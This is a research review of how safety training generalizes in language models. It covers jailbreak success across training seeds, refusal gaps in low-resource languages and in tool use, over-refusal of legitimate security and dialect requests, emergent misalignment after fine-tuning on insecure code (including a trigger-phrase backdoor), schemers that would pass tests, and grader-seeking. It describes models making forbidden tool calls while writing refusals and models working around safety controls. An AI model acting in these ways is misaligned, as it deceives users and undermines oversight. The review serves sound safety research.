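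*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind, covering 150 models with a billion parameters each. Jailbreaks are prompts that people write to get around a model's safety training. Chang and colleagues took models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, and gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs with different seeds. They measured how often each resulting model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, and how closely these rates matched between models.

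Two models from the same pretraining run, with different seeds for safety training, had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data and 0.779 for models with different data. Which prompts got past a model therefore depended much more on the pretraining run than on the data. Repeating a run with its original seed did not reproduce its weaknesses. Models from these repeats had a correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on the same data. Graphics processors don't always do their arithmetic in the same order, so tiny rounding differences can arise and grow over a long training run.

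All the models still shared most of the weaknesses. Chang and colleagues found that the 10 percent of prompts that worked most often on one model worked about 93 percent as often on a model from another run with the same data. A model's overall failure rate also depended more on the data than on the run, though the estimates are imprecise. The program that judged the responses missed many refusals, but the researchers found a similar difference between runs when they labeled the responses of four models by hand. A developer who retrains a model on the same data would have to repeat the safety tests, because some of the old results would no longer apply.

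Seeds also affect reward models, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on ordinary data. Their scores differed more on unfamiliar answers, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. A language model trained on one reward model's scores became closely tuned to the peculiarities of that reward model's scoring. Combining several reward models reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

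Results for agents that learn from reward are mixed. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports three training runs of an agent with 35 billion parameters that does machine learning tasks. With the simpler of two training methods, the agent succeeded on 46.8 to 48.8 percent of familiar kinds of task and 42 to 44 percent of unfamiliar ones, so success rates varied no more between runs on the unfamiliar tasks. But all three runs started from the same fine-tuned model, and agents with equal success rates can fail in different ways.

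In *Why2Speak* (2026), three training runs with the same reward differed in how their stated reasoning affected their behavior. The measured effect was +0.046 in one run, −0.070 in another and +0.110 in the third. If this also happens in larger systems, testing whether people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning may give a result that doesn't apply to the next training run.

### How much a set of runs can show

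These experiments give some support to both sides of the dispute over counting arguments. They show that training does not determine how a system behaves in situations it wasn't trained on, since runs with the same data and nearly the same test scores can behave differently there. But when researchers could identify what the runs had learned, it was often one of a few rules that people can describe in a sentence, as critics of counting arguments would expect.

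Repeated runs also give a direct estimate of how often training leads to each rule, but only for common outcomes, as in Mingard and colleagues' experiment. If one run in a thousand produced a schemer, a hundred runs would have about a 90 percent chance of producing none. Even a hundred runs take too much computing for large models. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each pretraining run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 graphics-processor hours.

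A more basic problem is that all the runs may learn the same wrong rule. McCoy and colleagues tested 100 runs on passive sentences. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers," but no run got more than 4 percent of such sentence pairs right. Anyone who took agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy would have been most confident in these answers, almost all of which were wrong.

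*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a similar result for a more worrying behavior. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers varied the learning schedule for one such task, hoping to avoid this effect. They found no run that fit the training data about as well and behaved better on the unrelated questions.

Changing only the seed reveals a small share of the models that a training procedure could produce with equally good test scores. D'Amour and colleagues expect that changing other choices, such as the optimizer or the batch size, would reveal many more. So even if models learn the same rule with every seed, they might not learn it with a different but equally reasonable training setup.

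The remedy also depends on whether the runs differ. If some runs learn the intended rule, developers can use a stress test to find one and keep it. If every run learns the wrong rule, training with more seeds won't help, and developers have to change something other than the seed, as Qin and colleagues did with the repeated statements. Both remedies require a test on which the two rules give different answers. For schemers, that test would have to present a convincing chance to take power.

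## Using agreement between models to predict accuracy on new data

A stress test needs unfamiliar inputs and their correct answers, which are often harder to get. A hospital with a new scanner, for example, has new images immediately but must wait for a specialist to label them. Researchers can sometimes estimate how accurate several models are by comparing their answers to the unlabeled inputs. The method relies on a regularity in how accuracy falls when the data change.

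### A line from old data to new

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, each on two sets of examples, one from the same source as the model's training data and one from a different source. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10 also had to classify a newer collection of photos of the same ten kinds of object, or the original test photos with artificial fog added.

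The researchers rescaled both accuracies with the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50 percent into 0, 84.1 percent into 1 and 97.7 percent into 2, so a gain from 97 to 98 percent counts for more than a gain from 50 to 51. After this step, the models usually fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old data) + b

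For 1,060 models on one newer version of CIFAR-10, the line accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation in rescaled accuracy. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on photos from later years, it accounted for 98.4 percent. Models built with much older methods fell on the same lines as neural networks. Training a model for longer or on more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it.

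There were clear exceptions. In one task, models look for tumors in tissue samples from a hospital that is not in the training data. Models that were right about 95 percent of the time on samples from the training hospitals scored from 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent on the new ones. The line also fit poorly when the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 photos, accounting for only 44 percent of the variation. That figure rose to 93 percent when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photos.

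Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation, based on a simple case with two classes of bell-shaped data. They prove that linear classifiers fall near a line if the data shift in a random direction chosen independently of the classifiers. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to whatever a classifier relies on, so the shift affects all the classifiers similarly. The line can disappear if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction.

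Belrose and Pope cite these results in their essay against counting arguments. But both accuracies come from examples the models had not trained on, so the line relates two measures of generalization. Accuracy on the training data can be a poor guide to generalization, as it was for the poisoned networks. The results are evidence that a model that does well on one test usually does well on a similar one. They are not evidence about which of the functions that fit the training data SGD will find, since a schemer and a well-intentioned model of equal skill would appear at the same point on the plot.

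### From agreement to accuracy

Researchers need labels for the new data to draw this line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate it without labels. They measured agreement, the share of inputs to which two models give the same answer, for hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 pairs of old and new datasets. When accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of networks followed one with almost the same slope and intercept. On one newer version of CIFAR-10, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, and the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. When accuracy did not follow a line, as with the tumor samples, agreement didn't either.

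This gives a procedure that needs no labels for the new data:

1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on the old data and on the new data.
2. Rescale these figures with the probit transform and fit a line.
3. If the fit is close, use its slope and intercept to convert each model's accuracy on the old data into a prediction for the new data.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 93.3 percent of the old inputs and 77.3 percent of the new ones. Another pair agrees on 84.1 percent and 61.8 percent. After rescaling, the first pair goes from 1.5 to 0.75 and the second from 1 to 0.3. The line through these points has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.6. If a model is right on 95 percent of the old data, its rescaled accuracy is 1.645, and the prediction is

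0.9 × 1.645 − 0.6 ≈ 0.88

which corresponds to about 81 percent on the new data. Two pairs are enough to draw a line, but checking whether the points really follow one takes many more.

A refined version of the procedure, which also uses each model's agreement with the others, had an average error of 1.1 percentage points on the newer version of CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points on the satellite images. On a second newer version of CIFAR-10, where the slopes of the two lines differed more, the error was 3.9 points. On the tumor samples it was 5.5 points, but none of the rival methods did better. The procedure also worked with snapshots of a single network at different stages of training.

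Baek and colleagues don't know why the two lines match. The networks' high accuracy can't be the reason, since pairs of inaccurate networks fit the pattern too. Other kinds of model often had an agreement line, but it didn't match their accuracy line.

### When disagreement equals error

Three of the same researchers had already found a simpler relationship between disagreement and error. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that two networks whose training differed only in the random seed disagreed about as often as each was wrong. When networks were trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights, they got 33.7 percent of the test images wrong on average, and pairs disagreed on 30.7 percent. Disagreement would have been close to zero if the networks had made the same mistakes, and about 67 percent if they had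 never been wrong about the same image.

Two functions chosen uniformly at random from all those that fit the training images would agree on about 10 percent of new images, because there are ten possible labels. The trained networks agreed on 69 percent. Training therefore constrained their behavior on new images much more than the count of functions suggests, although changing the seed still changed the answer for almost a third of the images.

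Jiang and colleagues proved that disagreement equals error, on average over runs, if the runs taken together are *calibrated*, meaning that the share of runs that choose a label matches how often that label is right. Suppose there are only two labels, and take all the images that 80 percent of runs call a cat. Two random runs disagree about such an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent. If 80 percent of these images really are cats, a random run mislabels on average 20 percent of the cats and 80 percent of the others, which is also 32 percent of these images. The same holds for any other split between the runs, so disagreement and error also match over all the images.

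Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this is circular. To check that the runs are calibrated on new data, someone has to label the data, and could then measure the error directly. We also can't safely assume that calibration carries over. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, and worse again on photos from a different source. Jiang and colleagues accept that their theorem requires either labels or prior knowledge that the runs are calibrated. In their tests with photos, art, cartoons and sketches, pretrained networks' disagreement roughly matched their error for most changes of style, but not for the change from photos to sketches.

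McCoy and colleagues' 100 versions of BERT show an extreme case of poor calibration on the passive sentences. Each version was wrong on at least 96 percent of the sentence pairs, but any two versions disagreed on at most 8 percent, because there were only two possible answers.

Disagreement between models is more reliable evidence about their accuracy than agreement is. When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error is at least half their rate of disagreement, whether or not they are calibrated. Agreement doesn't put an upper limit on their error, because any number of models can make the same mistake.

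### Models with a common origin

Models are especially likely to share mistakes if developers fine-tune them from the same pretrained model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways to make such models differ: starting the final layer from different random weights, shuffling the training examples, and training on different subsets of the data. All three produced an agreement line, but only the first reliably made it match the accuracy line. With the other two, the models agreed too often on new data, so the procedure would overestimate their accuracy.

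For image classifiers built on the pretrained model CLIP and tested on altered CIFAR-10 photos, the predictions were off by 15 percent of the true accuracy with random final layers and by 37 percent with shuffled examples. This gap was smaller for language models, whose weights all changed during fine-tuning.

The method also worked for language models fine-tuned from different pretrained models, including versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama. Their accuracies lay on a single line even though their pretraining data differed. Predictions for new kinds of text were off by less than 7 percent of the true score in each of six tests of answering questions about a passage or judging whether one sentence follows from another. But the method failed for pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned on the task. The researchers also did not study long written answers, which are most of what people now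 use language models for.

More recent evidence suggests that models from different developers may not be very independent either. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports an excess agreement of 0.056 between two models from 2024, compared with 0.178 between two models from 2026. Agreement with human readers grew by a similar factor, but the models were still much closer to each other than to the readers. The newest models were also the most capable, so the increase could come from either age or ability. Either way, a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a person would agree.

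### Noisy labels and missing shortcuts

The accuracy line can even slope downward. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label. They also corrupted labels with a probability of one half. Among networks that memorized all the training labels, those that did better on familiar images did worse on new ones. The relationship was positive, as usual, when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the networks did not fully memorize the noisy labels.

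To memorize a wrong label, a network has to use details unrelated to the right answer. Each detail may have little effect, but when many change at once, their combined effect can outweigh that of the features that matter. In simulations with a linear model and noisy labels, more training data raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on new data, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. Few real datasets are as noisy as the satellite images in this experiment, so the experiment shows that the reversal is possible but doesn't establish that it is common.

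A second criticism comes from Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that where the line does appear, it results from how people built the benchmarks. It is therefore not good evidence that shortcuts rarely do much harm in practice. A shortcut does harm only when the new data break the association it depends on. For example, the cow detector that relies on grass will do equally well on old and new photos if the cows stand on grass in both.

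Even a benchmark with a good line can contain such cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of new examples on which the line doesn't hold, and found groups whose members shared recognizable features. Such a search will find some failures by chance, but chance alone would be less likely to produce groups that make sense to a person. A good line for the whole benchmark therefore doesn't rule out that better models do worse on some kind of input.

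### Rare failures and hidden goals

Dangerous behavior could be far rarer than these groups. Giving a harmful answer to one request in a million lowers a model's accuracy by 0.0001 percentage points, while Baek and colleagues' predictions were typically off by a point or more. A predicted accuracy of 81 percent also doesn't show whether the model's mistakes are all harmless or include a few disasters.

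Agreement is still useful for finding inputs on which training has not determined a model's behavior. If several training runs give different answers on some kind of unlabeled input, developers know to examine it, even before anyone has decided which answer is right. This works only for inputs they have thought to collect, and only if the runs disagree on them.

Schemers could easily pass this check. A schemer that wants paperclips and one that wants staples would agree on every test question, because both would give the answers their developers want. They would behave differently from a well-intentioned model when they had a safe chance to take power. If developers could present that chance convincingly, they could observe what each model did and would not need to fit a line.

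## Tests of language model safety on unfamiliar styles of input

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but the training examples cover only some languages, formats and tones. People then use the models with many others, and as agents that act through software tools. These uses are a natural test of how far the trained refusals extend. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in general should refuse them in any style, while one that has only learned to refuse requests that look like its training examples should fail more often as the resemblance weakens.

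*Jailbroken* (2023) calls one cause of such failures "mismatched generalization". A model gets most of its abilities from pretraining on a broad range of text, while its safety training covers a narrower range. The model can therefore handle some inputs that its safety training didn't cover, and it may answer them competently when it should refuse. The coin agents similarly still avoided obstacles in levels where they no longer went for the coin.

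### The same requests in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three small open models the same requests in 23 languages. They sorted the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. High-resource languages, such as English and Japanese, each make up more than 1 percent of it, and low-resource languages, such as Swahili and Khmer, each make up less than 0.1 percent.

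The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 percent in the middle group and 43.9 percent in low-resource languages. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 85.6 percent in high-resource languages to 28.8 percent in low-resource ones, while Gemma-2-9B's fell only from 94.5 to 70.3 percent. In low-resource languages, the models also refused 9.8 percent of harmless requests.

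These figures count refusals, so they probably overstate how often the models gave harmful help. For example, a gibberish answer to a request in Khmer counts as a non-refusal even though it helps no one. The rates also depend on which judge is used. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared two automatic judges on ten African languages, and one classified considerably more answers as refusals than the other, perhaps partly because it could process long inputs in full.

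Other models show much smaller gaps between languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 2.0 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 18.5 percent in low-resource ones. The safest of the seven gave unsafe answers to 0.8 and 1.2 percent, respectively.

Government AI institutes jointly tested two mid-sized open models in ten languages, with people grading the answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that results in every language, including Swahili and Telugu, were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. The institutes mostly ran each test once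 and had few graders per language, so small differences mean little.

Anthropic publishes similar tests of its Claude models. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to between 97.5 and 98.1 percent of harmful requests in each of seven languages, with English near the bottom of that range. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, responded harmlessly more often in Hindi (99.6 percent) than in English (98.4 percent). But it also refused 1.1 percent of harmless requests in Hindi, compared with 0.4 percent in English, so it may have been more cautious in Hindi rather than better at recognizing harm.

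All seven languages are widely spoken, so the results are weak evidence about Khmer or Yoruba. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that most published safety evaluations give one score per system, sometimes with a table for the largest languages. It also recommends that native speakers write or check the test requests, because machine translations don't reflect how people speak.

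### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to recognize the harm, or may have recognized it and answered anyway. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues compared each model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests in high-resource languages, and turned the average difference into a harmfulness score. They then scored requests in the other languages.

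The score still separated harmful from harmless requests. In most languages, including some where the model usually failed to refuse, a randomly chosen harmful request had a more than 85 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores on average, so fewer of them reached the range where the model refuses.

Suppose that the scores of harmful requests follow a bell curve and that the model refuses every request that scores above a fixed threshold. If the average score drops by 1.3 standard deviations, the refusal rate falls from 87.9 to 43.9 percent. If the scores of harmless requests drop by the same amount, the two groups remain as easy to tell apart as before.

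Aziz and colleagues partly repaired the failure without retraining the models. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to adjust the threshold, then strengthened or weakened the internal signal accordingly. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. Some harmful requests got through even with a stronger signal, so a misplaced threshold doesn't explain every failure.

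### When safety training carries over

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that training models in English to avoid toxic text also made them less toxic in other languages. The effect carried over better to languages in which the model could match English sentences to their translations. The study did not include low-resource languages.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that languages with good safety training share an internal signal for refusal, but that the signal taken from Yoruba transferred poorly to other languages in most of the models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) notes that Yoruba was the only truly low-resource language among the 14 in that study, so the finding may not hold for other languages with little data.

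The rate of harmful answers depends on the model as well as the language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports results for models whose safety training used only high-resource languages. On one multilingual test, Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to 1.16 percent of requests and Qwen3-8B to 5.88 percent. On a second test, Qwen3-8B's rate was 23.39 percent.

These results suggest that safety training carries over to new inputs when the model already represents them much like the inputs in its safety training. This fits the idea that simplicity depends on what a learner already knows. "Refuse harmful requests in any language" is a simple rule for a network that represents a request's meaning separately from its language, but a network that doesn't would have to learn to refuse in each language separately.

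A language that is rare on the web is probably rare in safety data too, so a model's low refusal rate in that language could come from weak understanding, missing safety examples or both. To separate these causes, researchers could add safety examples in that language while leaving pretraining unchanged, and see how much of the gap in refusal rates with more common languages disappears.

### From words to actions

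A model's safety can differ between chat and tool use even when the language stays the same. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 384 harmful requests each as ordinary chat, then matching requests with tools available, such as a tool that retrieves patient records. Fixed rules checked whether each tool call did something forbidden. The table covers the tests with ordinary prompts, without added pressure, and its last three columns include only requests that the model had refused in chat.

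| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, overall | With neutral instructions | With a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Command R looks the safest with tools mainly because it rarely used them. It made a tool call for only 11 percent of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The tool versions of the requests also named particular tools, so some of the gap between chat and tool use could come from this change in wording. A reminder about safety nearly eliminated the gap in Gemma but left a large one in Qwen, so the models differ in how easily instructions can restore the behavior they show in chat.

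*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same kind of failure in six more capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Sometimes a model made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its written answer. This happened 219 times even with a safety reminder in the instructions. Changing the instructions shifted the share of interactions without forbidden calls by 21 percentage points in the most stable model and by 57 in the least stable. Most of the test scenarios used adversarial framing, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

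A model that writes a refusal while taking the forbidden action also misleads the user. Instructions can affect a model's honesty in other ways too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that this model was more willing than other recent Claude models to say something it knew was false when its instructions called for it and it judged the harm to be low.

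As with languages, the models often seem to detect the harm without refusing. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that researchers could read harmfulness from a model's internal activity about as well with tools as in chat, but that the threshold for refusal differed. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that the refusal signal separated harmful from harmless requests less well when the input used an agent's format. These findings are compatible if a model represents harm separately from the decision to refuse.

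To test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe actions, Gupta and colleagues restored it to its level in chat. This prevented between 13 and 90 percent of unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, so the weaker signal explains much of the failure in some models but little of it in others. Restoring the signal mostly stopped the model from using a tool at all, and rarely made it choose a safer call.

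Anthropic reports that its September 2026 model responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of harmful chat requests across seven languages without additional instructions, and to 99.53 percent with the instructions Anthropic uses in its own chat product. The model refused 90.3 percent of malicious requests as a coding agent and 85.7 percent of harmful tasks when it controlled a computer. The chat, coding and computer-control tests used different requests, so the differences between their rates don't measure how well refusal carries over from one setting to another.

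### Refusing what only looks dangerous

Models also refuse harmless requests, and which ones they refuse is further evidence about the rule they have learned. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized competition in which people defended computer systems against attack, and all the requests were legitimate. Models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2 percent of similar requests without them. Stating that the work was authorized did not remove the effect.

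These models gave words like "exploit" a lot of weight even when the context suggested that the request was harmless. Such a word can be reasonable evidence of danger when a model has no other information about the user. But a rule based on these cues can wrongly flag harmless requests that contain alarming words and miss harmful requests that avoid them.

A request's grammar can also be a cue. *SORRY-Bench*, a 2024 test of refusals, included 20 variations of each harmful request because earlier studies had found that models respond differently to questions and commands. *Mood Matters* (2026) rewrote 100 harmful requests, and 100 harmless ones that resemble them, in seven grammatical forms that varied the mood, tense or voice. The rewriting was meant to preserve what each request asks for, so a model applying a general rule about harm should respond in nearly the same way to every form. *Mood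 Matters* concludes that sensitivity to sentence structure undermines safety training.

Unfamiliar language can lead to too much refusal as well as too little. *Mizan* (2026), a test of Iraqi Arabic, found that Claude Fable 5 refused six of 50 harmless questions about the dialect, including one about the meaning of the everyday word "khosh". It refused none in standard Arabic, and no other system refused any of the questions. The refusals came with the label "cyber" and no generated text, which suggests that a separate safeguard blocked the questions before the model could answer. When Anthropic released the model, it said that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Six refusals are too few to give a reliable rate.

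Models differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of South Asian languages, Mistral-7B refused 61.6 percent of harmless requests in Punjabi. *HealMed* (2026) asked four commercial models medical questions in nine languages and found few refusals. GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 0.44 percent overall and 2 percent in Zulu, while the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent overall. Without additional instructions, Anthropic's September 2026 model refused none of the harmless requests in its main chat test. Safety training therefore doesn't have to cause needless refusals, at least on tests that developers know about.

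The form of the safety training examples affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on explanations of why a request is harmful with training on the same explanations plus a stock refusal sentence. Models trained on the explanations alone answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful. Varying the wording of the refusal helped, but less than leaving it out. A fixed refusal sentence may make it easier for a model to connect refusing with superficial features of the request.

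### Neither arbitrary nor general

Aziz and colleagues found that in low-resource languages, models refused 43.9 percent of harmful requests and 9.8 percent of harmless ones. If safety training determined behavior only in the languages it covers, and chance decided the rest, models would refuse harmful requests in other languages no more often than harmless ones. But the models refused harmful requests only half as often in Swahili or Khmer as in English or Japanese, so they had not fully learned the intended rule. Refusal seems to weaken gradually as requests look less like those in the safety data.

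This explanation could become circular if researchers called an input "distant" only after a model had failed on it. Aziz and colleagues avoided this problem for languages by sorting them by their share of Common Crawl, without looking at refusal rates. That share is still a rough guide, because it measures the amount of web text, not safety data. Nobody has a comparable measure for grammatical forms or tools, let alone for an opportunity to take power. Developers can test a list of languages and add training examples where refusal is weak, but they can't yet calculate how far a new kind of situation lies from their safety data.

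Failing to refuse is also different from acting harmfully without being asked. In all these tests of harmful requests, the user supplies the harmful aim, so a model that complies in Khmer may only be following instructions, as it was trained to do, and need not have a harmful goal of its own. A schemer, however, might refuse every harmful request in all 23 languages to look safe. Refusal rates therefore show how one trained disposition extends to new inputs, but they don't estimate how often training produces schemers.

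The two kinds of behavior can also change in different directions from one model to the next. Anthropic found that its September 2026 model cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Anthropic also monitored its own use of the model and found that the model worked around safety controls without being asked to in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own.

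## Training experiments and an incident that show which dispositions spread

Researchers can also train a language model on one narrow task and check whether unrelated dispositions change. The best-known experiment of this kind used code with security flaws.

### Insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code containing a security flaw that neither the request nor the answer mentioned. They then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, for example proposing that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent.

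Betley and colleagues ran controls that narrow down the cause. Models trained on the same requests with secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect. Insecure code was not enough either, because training on it left the model almost unchanged when the user explained that the code was for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The effect seems to come from training the model to secretly give people dangerous code, which a helpful assistant would not do. The insecure-code models also refused harmful requests more often than models trained to comply with them, but gave more hostile answers to innocent questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) likewise distinguishes this effect, known as emergent misalignment, from weakened refusals.

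In another version, the answers contained flaws only when the request included a particular trigger phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers about half the time with the phrase and almost never without it, so a developer who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before the original emergent misalignment result came out found it highly unexpected. The paper reproduced the effect in models from three families, the smallest with half a billion parameters, using new datasets such as bad medical advice. These models gave coherent answers 99 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for earlier ones, so garbled text can't explain their behavior. Training a single rank-1 adapter, a very small set of extra weights, was enough to produce the effect.

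### Why the narrow rule is harder to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice can fit the data by following at least two rules. It can give bad advice about medicine and otherwise behave as before, or it can be harmful in general. Training tends to produce the general rule, even though the narrow one seems the more natural reading of the data.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated why in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025). They first had to show that a model could learn the narrow rule. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not work well, because the models tended to become harmful either everywhere or nowhere. Penalizing differences from the original model's answers on subjects outside medicine did work. The penalty used KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The resulting model gave bad medical advice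 but was otherwise mostly normal.

The researchers then compared the two solutions on the medical data alone. The general solution was more *efficient*, meaning that it reached a lower loss for a given size of change to the model. It was also more *stable*, meaning that its loss rose more slowly when they added noise to each solution. When they removed the penalty and kept training the narrow model, it drifted towards general harmfulness. A later paper on these experiments reports that the general change also has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that the change uses a distinction already present in the model.

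Both measures have a connection with parameter volume, if we measure volume around the pretrained weights instead of around zero. Suppose that random changes to the weights follow a bell curve with the same spread σ in every direction. The probability density at distance r is then proportional to

e^(−r²/2σ²).

If the general solution lies 10σ away and the narrow one 12σ away, the density is e^22 (about 3.6 billion) times higher at the general solution. Stability concerns the size of the region around each solution. If the general solution can tolerate changes 10 percent larger in each of 1,000 directions, its region is 1.1^1000 (about 10^41) times larger. A solution that tolerates larger changes usually has a lower learning coefficient too.

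These numbers are illustrations, and Turner and colleagues did not measure volume. Scherlis and Belrose found that noise in random directions can miss the directions that contribute most to volume. Gradient descent also starts at the pretrained weights and may reach nearby solutions first, which could explain the efficiency result without volume. The drift away from the narrow solution is harder to explain this way, because training had already reached that solution.

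*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* gives further evidence that pretraining matters. The researchers searched for a less harmful solution using 29 learning schedules, but only for one combination of model and subject. They also found that harmful behavior spread unevenly across the test questions, and that they could predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be from its internal activity on those questions before the narrow fine-tuning.

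Counting functions would lead one to expect the opposite, because far more functions give bad medical advice and behave without any pattern elsewhere than are harmful across the board. The result is also a reason not to assume that a bias toward simplicity makes a network safe. For a network trained on a lot of text about villains, "be harmful" may be a simpler rule than "be harmful about medicine and nothing else".

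### How reliable the rates are

The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which changing the judge or the threshold substantially changed the rates for the same answers. The usual score also doesn't separate harmful intent from a general loss of ability. A model that has become worse at medicine, for example, may give dangerous advice by mistake. To separate the two, the paper's own benchmark covers eight kinds of bad behavior, pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless control, and reports ability, coherence and refusals separately.

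Researchers had disagreed about whether mixing harmless data into the training prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to how the models were tested, because longer test prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar problem in the training data. Its experiments reproduced the harmful behavior, and at first a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once. But this quick recovery was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad examples. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could repeatedly get worse and recover. The paper concludes that the phenomenon is much more brittle than earlier work implied, and may partly reflect surface features of the data.

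Several groups have produced the effect, but a figure such as 20 percent is specific to one model, one dataset and one list of questions. The models also reveal their hostility when asked innocent questions, which a schemer would avoid.

### Models that try to please the grader

Reinforcement learning could spread a different disposition. A program called a grader scores the model's work, and the model may learn to aim for high scores instead of what its developers want. Both aims produce the same behavior whenever the grader gives high scores to what the developers intended.

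Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about the grader. They fine-tune the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that describe the grader's preferences as fact. They don't put this information in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model can't copy an example from them.

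Early versions of the experiment described only one party's preferences, and the models assumed that other parties shared them. The researchers therefore train two copies of each model on opposite stories. In one, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python) and users prefer loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If R is the share of programs with comprehensions, the measure is

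R(grader prefers comprehensions, users loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users comprehensions).

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers first convert each share p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that a change still shows when the share is already close to 0 or 100 percent.

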